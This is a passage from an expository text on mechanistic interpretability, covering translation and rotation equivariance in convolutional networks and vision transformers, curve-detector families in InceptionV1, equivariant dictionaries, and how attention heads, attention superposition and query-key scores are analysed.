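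A claim about a single residual-stream neuron therefore needs a comparison with other directions. If a neuron predicts that a text is French, the experimenter can compare its performance on held-out text with that of a fitted direction and that of the best of many random directions, using as many random directions as neurons searched. A neuron that clearly beats the random directions and comes close to the fitted one is a reasonable candidate for a feature, and an intervention can then test it. If the neuron only matches the random directions, its label reflects the researcher's choice of coordinates.

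## Translation equivariance: one filter, many places

After choosing which directions in a layer to study, researchers must still decide how many features those directions represent. A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions, so a few hundred sets of weights can produce hundreds of thousands of activations. Most of these activations come from the same detectors repeated at different positions. Equivariance describes this repetition precisely.

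### Shifting the input shifts the activations

A function $f$ is equivariant to a set of transformations if transforming the input transforms the output in a matching, predictable way. For every transformation $g$ in the set,

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x).$$

On the left, $g$ acts on the input, and on the right it acts on the activations, where it may be a different operation. The function is invariant if the output doesn't change, so that $f(g \cdot x) = f(x)$. *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) gives the example of rotating a molecule. The atoms' types are invariant, while the forces on them are equivariant because they turn with the molecule.

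A small convolution has both properties. For example, a filter with weights $(-1, 1)$ followed by ReLU computes $y_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_{t+1} - x_t)$, which is positive wherever the input increases.

| Input | Activations | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 5 5 0 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 0 0 0 0 | 5 |
| 0 0 0 0 5 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 5 0 0 0 | 5 |

Moving the input two places to the right moves the activation two places to the right, so the list of activations is equivariant. The highest activation is invariant. Nothing here depends on the particular weights. If the shifted input is $x'_t = x_{t-s}$, then

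$$y'_t = \sigma\left(\sum_j W_j\, x_{t-s+j} + b\right) = y_{t-s},$$

because the same $W_j$ and $b$ apply at every position.

For the whole network to be translation-equivariant, its other layers must be too. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a normalisation layer is translation-equivariant only if its learned scales and offsets are the same at every position. The scales can still differ between channels.

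### Why 784 activations count as one feature

A channel is the output of one filter at all positions. On a grid of 28 by 28 positions, its 784 activations show where one detector fired, so they don't count as 784 features. If the channel is polysemantic, the detector may respond to several features, but each is still one feature, not 784. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, count this reuse of one detector among their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, who face tens of thousands of translated copies of a visual feature where a convolutional network has one neuron.

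For the same reason, researchers fitting a dictionary to a convolutional layer normally treat each position as a separate example, giving the sparse autoencoder the activations of all channels there. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled ten positions from each training image, favouring those with large activations because most positions show background and produce only small ones. The resulting atoms apply everywhere on the grid, whereas a dictionary fitted to the whole grid at once would need a separate atom for every place a curve could appear. For vision transformers, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise fits the dictionary to the vectors of single image patches.

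### The rotated copies that InceptionV1 learned

Convolution builds in translation but not rotation. If a network needs to detect curves at every angle, training has to produce a separate detector for each one. Olah and colleagues found that it does so in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. They describe ten neurons in one early layer, mixed3b, that all detect curves, each at a different orientation. Write their activations at one position as

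$$f(x) = \left(\mathrm{curve}_1(x), \dots, \mathrm{curve}_{10}(x)\right).$$

Rotating the image around that position roughly reorders the ten numbers, so they are approximately equivariant to rotation. The weights have the same symmetry. A curve detector receives positive weights from earlier curve detectors at its own orientation and negative weights from those at the opposite orientation, and this pattern rotates with the detector's orientation.

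Many other families follow the same pattern. Line and edge detectors repeat after 180 degrees instead of 360, because a line looks the same after half a turn, and some texture detectors repeat after 90. Circle detectors come in several sizes, usually in different layers, and the middle layers contain mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts. Some families are missing an expected member, a gap that Olah and colleagues call a hole. This can't happen when the symmetry is built in, because the architecture supplies every copy.

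To test whether they were seeing families only because they were looking for them, Olah and colleagues trained another network. Half its neurons came in 16 rotated copies by design, and the other half were invariant to rotation. If the families in InceptionV1 are real, this network should learn one template for each. In the corresponding layer, they found counterparts of the curve, boundary, fur and "divot" detectors. The network classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, so the result is evidence about which features form, not about whether the design is good.

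Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied the ten neurons much more closely. They rotated images that excited one neuron and recorded the activations of the whole family. As one neuron's activation fell, the next one's rose. Simple drawings of curves could raise a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Images labeled as clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of one neuron's activity when each image was weighted by how strongly the neuron fired, and many of the remaining images contained faint curves that the labels had missed. The family left two large gaps in the range of orientations. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two quite different orientations, partly filled these gaps.

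### The missing curve detectors

Superposition could explain the gaps if the network stores some orientations as combinations of neurons. Gorton tested this by training a sparse autoencoder on part of the same layer and measuring each latent's response to drawn curves of many angles and sizes. Some latents closely matched the known neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to orientations for which no neuron existed.

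One double curve neuron contributed mainly to three latents: two that each detected a single curve, and a third that still detected both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error. When Gorton trained further autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties, this latent weakened and the two single-curve latents strengthened. That fits the suspicion, but a stronger penalty would favour describing each curve with one latent instead of two whether or not the third latent was an error. Gorton presents these results as examples rather than a systematic survey, and they show what the latents respond to but not how the network uses them.

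Ten was therefore a count of neurons. Probably no other number would be a better count of curve features, because orientation is continuous, and Gorton mentions evidence that the curve detectors form a continuous family. The most compact description is a single curve feature with an angle, much like the circle of weekdays in language models. Researchers can count features "up to symmetry" in this way whenever they can show that the features are transformed copies of each other.

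InceptionV1's layout also shapes its features. Its later layers split into parallel branches with filters of different widths. Gorton first trained autoencoders on single branches, assuming that each feature would sit in the branch whose filter size suited it best. A later autoencoder, trained on all of mixed3b, showed that this was only partly true. Curve detectors were among the latents most concentrated in the branch with 5-by-5 filters, but even the most concentrated latent had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and many latents were spread across branches.

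*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this to the next five layers, using an autoencoder that keeps the 32 most active latents and sets the rest to zero. The 5-by-5 branch leaned towards complex shapes in the first of these layers and towards animals in the others, moving from animals in particular poses to particular breeds of dog. In one layer, colour latents drew heavily on the branch with 1-by-1 filters, which makes sense because detecting a colour doesn't require comparing neighbouring positions. But the specialisation is partial. In the same layer, latents for animal parts had about 40% to 60% of their weight in the 5-by-5 branch, so an autoencoder trained on a single branch would miss part of almost every feature.

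### Dictionaries with the symmetry built in

Suppose a network represents a feature in eight orientations, each along a different direction. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes this most sparsely with eight latents, only one of which is active at a time, and doesn't show that the eight are related. Erdogan and Lucic designed an equivariant sparse autoencoder that needs only one latent, plus a matrix $M$ that all the latents share. Let $\psi(x)$ be the network's activations on image $x$, and let $g^p x$ be the image after $p$ turns by the same angle.

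1. Choose one version of each image as its standard orientation, and call it $x$.
2. Train $M$ to predict what a turn does to the activations, so that $\psi(g^p x) \approx M^p \psi(x)$.
3. Train the autoencoder to rebuild the standard activations $\psi(x)$ whichever rotated version it receives. This pushes the encoder to give every version the same coefficients $f_i$.
4. Multiply the result by $M^p$ to recover the activations for the rotated image.

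The decoder is linear, so if we leave out its constant term, the last step amounts to

$$M^p \sum_i f_i\, d_i = \sum_i f_i \left(M^p d_i\right).$$

The coefficients stay fixed while each atom changes from $d_i$ to $M^p d_i$. An atom that $M$ leaves unchanged represents something invariant, such as the presence of a shape, while an atom that $M$ changes represents something that rotates with the image.

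For 100 features in eight orientations, the ordinary dictionary needs 800 latents and the equivariant one needs 100. But the equivariant dictionary also needs the matrix, which for activations with 256 entries has 65,536 numbers, about as many as 128 ordinary latents. Ignoring its larger encoder, the equivariant dictionary therefore saves parameters only once there are about 19 such features.

The reduction in latents also depends on whether whole images are rotated, because the method ties together rotated versions of a whole image. An upright photograph of a bicycle contains curves at every angle even though the photograph itself isn't rotated, so the dictionary would still need several latents for curves. The method suits images of galaxies or of cells under a microscope, where the orientation of the entire image is arbitrary.

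Erdogan and Lucic first checked whether a single matrix can describe the effect of a rotation. The scores below are the share of activation variance explained after rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. The last column gives the score from assuming the activations do not change.

| Network | Images | Learned matrix | No change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional autoencoder | Simple shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 |
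| Small fully connected autoencoder | Simple shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 |
| Pretrained vision transformer | Simple shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| ZooBot (convolutional) | Galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 |
| DinoBloom (vision transformer) | Blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 |

The matrix works well in every case, but the pretrained vision transformer's activations barely change under rotation, so there is little change for the matrix to capture. This difference shouldn't be attributed to the architecture, because the two small autoencoders had to reconstruct the image, and therefore preserve its orientation, while the vision transformer did not.

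The next test measured whether the latents are useful. Each image contained four shapes, and simple classifiers answered questions about it from reconstructions built with only a few latents. The scores are F1, averaged over the three networks. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The autoencoders kept four latents active per input, and the wide one had four times as many latents in total.

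| Question | Latents used | Ordinary | Ordinary, wide | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this shape present? | 1 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Is this shape present? | 16 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 16 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The advantage is largest for questions about orientation, but that comparison may overstate the method's benefit. Its reconstruction uses $p$, the number of turns, so it may contain information about orientation that the ordinary autoencoders had to extract. The smaller gain on questions about whether a shape is present is better evidence, because the answer does not depend on $p$.

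Results on real images also support it. The classifiers used only the latents, and the labels did not depend on orientation. Equivariant autoencoders gave the most accurate classifiers for four types of galaxy and 18 types of blood cell, and on galaxies these classifiers matched ones trained on the network's own activations. But equivariant autoencoders generally reconstructed those activations less well than ordinary autoencoders did, so choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error would generally have meant picking the less useful one.

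Group crosscoders address a related problem, which is how to find the families in the first place. A crosscoder, according to the note on the subject in the Transformer Circuits Thread, is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reads from and writes to several layers at once. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, replaced the several layers with 32 versions of one image, in 16 rotations and their mirror images. The encoder receives activations from the original only, and the decoder has to predict them for all 32 versions. Each atom therefore consists of 32 blocks, one for each version, and rotating a feature means moving its blocks around in a circle. Two latents belong to the same family if some such rearrangement makes their atoms nearly equal:

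$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\, \cos\left(d_i,\; g \cdot d_j\right).$$

On InceptionV1's mixed3b, grouping latents by this score produced clusters that largely matched the families researchers had earlier identified by eye. An ordinary autoencoder's latents separated less clearly. Comparing the blocks within one atom also reveals its symmetry. The blocks for a curve matched again only after a full turn, while those for a line matched after half a turn, as expected from their geometry. The drawback is that each atom is 32 times as long as usual, whereas the matrix $M$ stays the same size however many rotations there are. A group crosscoder keeps a separate latent for each orientation it finds, so it identifies the families without shrinking the dictionary.

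### Padding and striding

Exact translation equivariance requires a grid without edges, which real images don't have. Designers usually add a border of zeros to keep the output the same size as the input. If we apply the filter $(-1, 1)$ to the uniform input 5 5 5 5 5, every activation is zero. With one zero added at each end, the activations become 5 0 0 0 0 0. The filter now fires at the left edge, even though the image is uniform there. Later layers can carry this signal inwards, so that their activations depend on distance from the border.

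*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) demonstrated the effect with a small convolutional network trained to predict where each pixel lies. On its own, the network extracted hardly any position information without padding, more with one ring of zeros, and still more with two. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information survives even after a network averages each channel over the whole image, because the network encodes position in which channels are active.

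This matters for counting features, because two activations of one channel, one near the edge and one in the middle, come from the same weights but may no longer mean quite the same thing. Bozoukov reports latents that seem to respond only to animals on one side of the picture. Padding could make that possible, or such a latent might detect an animal to the left of its own position, which would be fully equivariant. Moving the animal together with its surroundings would distinguish these explanations. Gorton avoided the problem for the group crosscoder by sampling positions only inside a circle away from the border.

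Striding, which keeps only every second or fourth position, causes a different failure. Suppose we keep the first, third, fifth and seventh activations of the earlier filter.

| Input | All activations | Activations kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 5 5 0 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 5 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 5 0 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 5 5 0 | 0 0 0 0 5 0 0 | 0 0 5 0 |

With a stride of two, shifting the input by one place can make a detection appear where there was none, and shifting it two more places moves that detection by one. Exact equivariance is guaranteed only for shifts that are multiples of the stride. For a network that halves its resolution three times, from 224 pixels to 28 positions, those shifts are multiples of 8 pixels. It is still right to count one feature per channel in such a layer, but a feature's activation can vary with where an object falls on the grid.

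### What a vision transformer has to learn

A vision transformer begins with a very large stride. It cuts the image into patches that do not overlap, often 16 pixels wide, and passes every patch through the same linear layer (*Alias-Free ViT*, 2025). Attention and the MLPs also use the same weights for every patch. If the model had no information about position, moving an image by exactly one patch would just move the patch vectors, except at the edges. But moving it by five pixels changes the contents of every patch, and the architecture guarantees nothing about the result.

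*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a first-layer latent that fires on an L-shaped corner when it lines up with the patch grid, but not when the same corner falls across several patches. A convolutional filter with a stride of one would detect that corner anywhere. With 16-pixel patches, a corner can sit in 256 positions relative to the grid, and the transformer can treat them alike only if it learns to.

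Training can make up much of the difference. In *The Lie derivative for measuring learned equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how far models depart from equivariance and found that trained transformers can be more equivariant than convolutional networks. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. Weight sharing is therefore a poor guide to how equivariant a trained network is.

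Designers can also build the symmetry into the model. *Alias-Free ViT* changes the attention and the nonlinear functions, and reaches about 99% consistency when images shift by fractions of a pixel and wrap around at the edges, but it needs more computation. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) handles rotation and reflection partly by using one embedding for all positions that these operations exchange, such as the four corners.

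Most vision transformers break translation symmetry by design, because they need information about each patch's position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) examines four models that add a learned position vector to each patch at the start. In each model, about 20 of an autoencoder's 3,840 latents responded to particular bands of rows or columns, and together they covered the grid like a coordinate system. In the main model, a probe could identify a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time. Zeroing these position latents reduced this to 22.9%, while zeroing random latents left it at 99.1%. Moving the position latents' activity from patch to patch, with the image unchanged, lowered classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points, so the models use this information.

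Four other models used rotary embeddings, which encode only how far apart two patches are. Mannes and colleagues conclude that these models have no such coordinate latents, though they also found autoencoders unreliable on them. The models still recovered absolute position to some extent. A few layers in, probes for row and column were 95% to 100% accurate for patches at the edge of the image but only 14% to 56% accurate in the interior. So these transformers, like convolutional networks with zero padding, use the border to derive absolute positions from relative ones.

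### Dictionaries from both kinds of network

Recent dictionary studies find much the same visual content in convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* labelled about 6,600 latents from all layers of three vision transformers. As in convolutional networks, early latents responded to colours, edges and simple textures, and later ones to objects and their parts. The second layer of one model contained curve detectors, each tuned to a different angle, that together covered all angles. Neither architecture builds in rotation equivariance, so both apparently learned these detectors because images contain curves at every angle.

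*SALVE* (2025) applied the same procedure to a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. It found class-specific latents in both, and in the transformer's example images, the latents for churches and spaniels corresponded to the right part of the picture. *FaCT* (2025) found class-specific concepts, as well as concepts shared between classes, in both a convolutional DenseNet and a vision transformer. These comparisons rest largely on selected examples. They show that similar latents exist in both architectures, but not what fraction of each dictionary has a counterpart in the other.

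The location where a latent fires is a less reliable guide to what it represents in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. In a convolutional layer, each position responds to a window centred on the matching part of the image, so researchers often enlarge the coarse activation map and lay it over the picture. According to *FaCT*, this practice does not carry over to vision transformers, because their attention layers can bring information to a patch from anywhere in the image. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) gives an extreme case from a dictionary of 32,000 latents for the vision transformer DINOv2, where some of the latents that matter for classification fire everywhere except on the object. Someone who labelled such a latent by the bright area of its enlarged map would describe the background, even though the latent depends on the object.

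## Attention heads: components, not features

In language models too, attention can move information about an earlier word into the vector for a later one. Researchers often explain this one attention head at a time, for example by saying that a certain head copies names. But a head is a component of the network and may not correspond to any single feature.

### The two maps in a head

Besides the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ introduced earlier, a head has a fourth, $O$. $Q$ and $K$ give each position a query and a key, $V$ gives it a short value vector, and $O$ turns values back into vectors the size of the residual stream. When position $t$ attends to an earlier position $s$,

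$$\text{score}_{ts} = (Q x_t)\cdot(K x_s) = x_t^\top (Q^\top K)\, x_s, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\,(OV)\, x_s ,$$

where $a_{ts}$ are the same softmax weights as before. The query-key product $Q^\top K$ scores pairs of positions, which determines where the head attends. The value-output product $OV$ determines what it copies from there. Since $OV$ acts only on $x_s$, the token at $t$ affects how much the head copies from position $s$ but not which vector it copies.

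In GPT-2 small, the residual stream vector has 768 entries, while each head's query, key and value vectors have 64. The head's query-key and value-output weight products are therefore 768-by-768 matrices of rank at most 64. A head can write along up to 64 independent directions, whereas an MLP neuron writes along one.

Nothing in this computation fixes the coordinates of the query and key vectors. Take any invertible matrix $M$, and replace $Q$ with $MQ$ and $K$ with $M^{-\top}K$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose. Every score stays the same:

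$$(MQx_t)\cdot(M^{-\top}Kx_s) = x_t^\top Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} K x_s = (Qx_t)\cdot(Kx_s).$$

For example, the query $(1, 2)$ and the key $(3, 1)$ have a score of 5. With

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the query becomes $(4, 2)$ and the key becomes $(1.5, -0.5)$, and the score is still $6 - 1 = 5$. The values have the same freedom, because $NV$ and $ON^{-1}$ have the same product as $V$ and $O$ for any invertible $N$. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, leaves fewer choices of $M$.

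A single entry of a query or key is therefore as arbitrary as a neuron in a purely linear network. The head's design doesn't favour any coordinates, though training still could, as Adam does in the residual stream.

### The argument for heads as units

One reason to treat whole heads as units is that the network's code separates them. Each head applies its own softmax, so mixing two heads generally changes the network's function, while mixing the coordinates inside one head does not. In this respect, the architecture singles out heads much as ReLU singles out neurons. But training can still spread one computation across several heads.

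*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines this by splitting the combined matrices of all the heads in a layer into rank-one pieces. A piece can lie in one head or extend across them all. In one layer of a 67-million-parameter language model, no query or key piece lay entirely in one head. That is only weak evidence of a shared computation, so the researchers examined one query piece and one key piece that were active on nearly every token. Together, the two raise the attention scores of recent tokens.

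The layer contains a typical "previous token head", which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

Another reason is that removing one or a few heads can have a specific effect. The usual example is the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern, such as by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" when "Harry Potter" occurred earlier. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) reports that removing such heads largely prevents a model from doing the corresponding tasks.

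The size of the effect also depends on the other heads. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". To stop the repetition, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, removing a head might change little even though the model normally relies on it.

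Heads can also produce an answer jointly, through the sum of their outputs. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined how the language model Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, including Italy and Rome, whether or not those facts answer the prompt. Other heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject. MLPs also promote many countries. Most of these contributions would not produce the right answer alone, but all of them raise Italy's score.

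Chughtai and colleagues also split each head's output by the position it came from. Some heads did both jobs at once, copying facts from the subject and a range of possible answers from the relation.

The remaining reason is that some heads have jobs that people can describe. But these descriptions often come from one narrow task, and the head may do something else on ordinary text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across a large dataset, to re-examine a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. The head does attend from one line break to the previous one, but it also attends from "776" to "1" when the model reads 1776 as two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Unexpectedly,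 the behaviour with years was strong only for years up to 1986.

The same study found that the earlier description of one head was too narrow. Previous work had connected the head with choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, although they aren't fully convinced. Some heads may be good units, but researchers can't assume that any given head is.

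### Attention superposition

An attention feature is a relation between two positions that the network uses to move information, such as "this earlier token followed the last occurrence of the current one". Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer can implement more attention features than it has heads by spreading each feature over several heads and using each head for several features.

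Superposition of activation directions is different from heads sharing attention features, because it concerns how many features fit in a vector at one position. Either could occur without the other. A layer might have a separate head for every attention feature and still read overlapping directions from the residual stream, and heads could share attention features even if those directions were all at right angles.

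*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reserves the term "attention superposition" for layers that spread their computations over a smaller number of heads. Neither a head that performs several computations nor a computation shared by several heads is enough to establish it. Luger and colleagues point out that a single head can write its different results along different directions, so later layers can tell them apart without help from other heads.

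The first toy example of attention superposition turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes one-layer transformers trained on rules called skip-trigrams. Under two such rules, if token 0 came earlier, the next token might be 4 when the current token is 1 and 5 when the current token is 2. A single head that attends to token 0 can't follow both rules. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that the value-output map depends only on the source token, so the head copies the same vector in both cases. When the data contained more conflicting rules than there were heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads, which looked like attention superposition.

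Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that two heads can follow many of these rules without error. One head always attends to the current token and promotes the answer that would be right if token 0 had come earlier. The other head cancels this answer unless token 0 is present. When the current token is 1, the two heads work as follows.

| Did token 0 come earlier? | Head A | Head B | Sum |
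|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Promotes 4 | Attends to token 0 and writes nothing | Promotes 4 |
| No | Promotes 4 | Attends to the current token and suppresses 4 | Nothing |

This is a conditional computation, and it doesn't require the heads to store overlapping attention features. Heads in trained models divide the work less neatly, but the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

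A later toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) is closer to superposition of activation directions. The researchers generated data with five attention features and trained a model to reproduce it with two heads. The five features formed a regular geometric arrangement, similar to those Elhage and colleagues found for activation directions, but generally only when the value-output matrices were sparse. The researchers also gave the model the five attention patterns and let it mix them linearly, so it never had to produce a pattern with queries, keys and softmax. The experiment shows that two heads can hold five attention features under favourable conditions, but it doesn't show that heads in real models do this.

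### Dictionaries in place of heads

The simplest way to avoid choosing heads as units is to train a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of an attention layer. The autoencoder can use one latent for a result that several heads write together, and separate latents for different results written by the same head. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Progress on Attention* that such latents are broadly interpretable and include ones for induction. But these latents describe only what arrives at a position, not why the heads attended where they did, and the heads that contribute to a latent vary from prompt to prompt.

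Jermyn and colleagues therefore trained multi-token transcoders, which replace a layer's heads with a large set of units. Each unit detects a direction at the source position, moves its activity using a fixed combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes a direction at the destination. They compared these transcoders with a version in which each unit could use only one head. In an 18-layer transformer, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error. Its units also connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often.

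They considered this moderate evidence for attention superposition. Restricting a flexible model usually makes it less accurate, so the loss in interpretability may be stronger evidence than the loss in accuracy. Another experiment suggested that attention features can extend across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active latents as two separate autoencoders.

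Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, goes further by learning new attention patterns. He and colleagues trained it to predict an attention layer's output from the layer's input, using thousands of small heads. Each Lorsa head $h$ has one reading direction $v_h$ and one writing direction $o_h$. Its activity at position $t$ is

$$z_{h,t} = \sum_{s \le t} a^{(h)}_{ts}\,(v_h \cdot x_s),$$

where the weights $a^{(h)}_{ts}$ come from queries and keys as usual. At each position, Lorsa keeps only the heads with the largest activities and adds up $z_{h,t}\,o_h$ for those. The same formula shows which earlier tokens produced a head's activity.

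| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa heads per layer | Active Lorsa heads per token | Separate sets of query-key weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 | 256 |

Many Lorsa heads are narrower versions of known heads. One in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from two of the original heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, several Lorsa heads respond to the numbers in simple sums. For "36+62=", three of them together identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, which leaves only 36.

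When He and colleagues had a language model score how well explanations matched the activity of Lorsa heads and of sparse autoencoder latents, Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

Lorsa does not fully separate the attention features, because groups of Lorsa heads share their queries and keys. To save parameters, He and colleagues introduced this sharing after finding that smaller query and key vectors hurt performance. Most Lorsa heads were also inactive, as were most latents of the autoencoders trained on attention outputs. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) proposes initializing each Lorsa head within the directions that one of the original heads uses.

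The single reading and writing directions also have a drawback. They split a general behaviour such as copying into many units, one for each kind of content, as Luger and colleagues note. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped units with similar attention patterns, they found groups of all sizes and no natural boundary between narrow and broad behaviours. The number of attention features may therefore depend on how finely one divides them.

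About 25% of Lorsa's learned units draw on several original heads, which He and colleagues present as evidence of attention superposition. But Lorsa's units need not match the network's own. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together. The Lorsa head for "you" would not meet that standard, because both original heads behind it are recognisable induction heads.

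### Splitting the query-key matrix

None of these dictionaries gives a simple account of why a head attends to one token and not another. For that, researchers have to take apart the scores. One approach uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one terms:

$$Q^\top K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \text{score}_{ts} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_t)(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

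The directions $u_k$ are at right angles to each other, as are the directions $v_k$. Each term of the score pairs a direction at the attending position with one at the position it attends to. The change of coordinates $M$ doesn't change $Q^\top K$, so it doesn't change these directions either.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied this to GPT-2 small on sentences where the model must work out which of two people received something. For each score, they set aside as noise the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. But this rule tends to leave few terms anyway. If 64 independent draws from a standard normal distribution added up to 8, which isn't unusual, only about four would typically remain. Stronger evidence is that the remaining terms led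 back to earlier heads already known to matter for the task, and that interventions on these connections generally affected the model's performance.

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked why these directions should match features. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its attention head had to attend whenever the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. The head's leading pair of singular vectors lined up with those two features. They proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if they interfere only slightly.

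A head's singular vectors are at right angles to each other, so they could not match all of the head's features if those features overlapped strongly. In the toy model, the features that mattered to the head moved to right angles during training. Nobody can observe the features in GPT-2 and Pythia directly, so Franco and colleagues tested whether the scores split into few terms, as alignment predicts, and found evidence that they do.

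Small terms may be more than noise. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) removed a random selection of the smaller singular components from the attention matrices of Llama-2-7B. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 45.8% to 35.8%. They decomposed $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ separately, so this doesn't directly test the claim about scores.

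The useful directions don't have to be singular vectors. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the query-key space into small, interpretable subspaces. An attention score is high when the features of the query and key align in these subspaces.

### Explaining a score with pairs of latents

Another approach combines the query-key matrix with a dictionary. Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream as a sum of atoms $d_i$ with activities $f_i$. Substituting this sum at both positions gives

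$$\text{score}_{ts} \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_t)\, f_j(x_s)\,\left(d_i^\top Q^\top K\, d_j\right),$$

plus terms for the autoencoder's constants and errors. Every term names one latent at each position. Kamath and colleagues used this expansion on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the "Aunt Sally" example, part of the score came from latents for names of aunts and uncles at the word "Sally". When the researchers suppressed these latents in the keys of the relevant heads, and nowhere else, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

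One attention score can combine several independent matches. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", latents for "Mary" match latents for a token that follows "Mary", and latents for aunts' names also match each other. Pairs that mix the two matches contribute little to the score, so no single pair of directions could describe what these heads detect.

Luger and colleagues used the same method to explain a head that attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The head matched the "ea" sound at the end of one line with a line break after an "ee" sound. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns matches like this one into rules that describe how one latent at an earlier position and another at the current position raise or lower the activity of an output latent.

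These expansions explain individual scores, but softmax compares all the scores at once, so a head may attend to a token mainly because the other tokens scored lower. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms for those other tokens but have no automatic way to find the important ones. If the autoencoder misses something or divides it up badly, the expansion does too.

In their clearest example, Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow. They found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads", which do so when they don't. Both kinds of head use the same latents at the same two positions, but "yellow" and "banana" together raise the attention score in a concordance head and lower it in a discordance head. "Red" and "banana" do the opposite. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the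 model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

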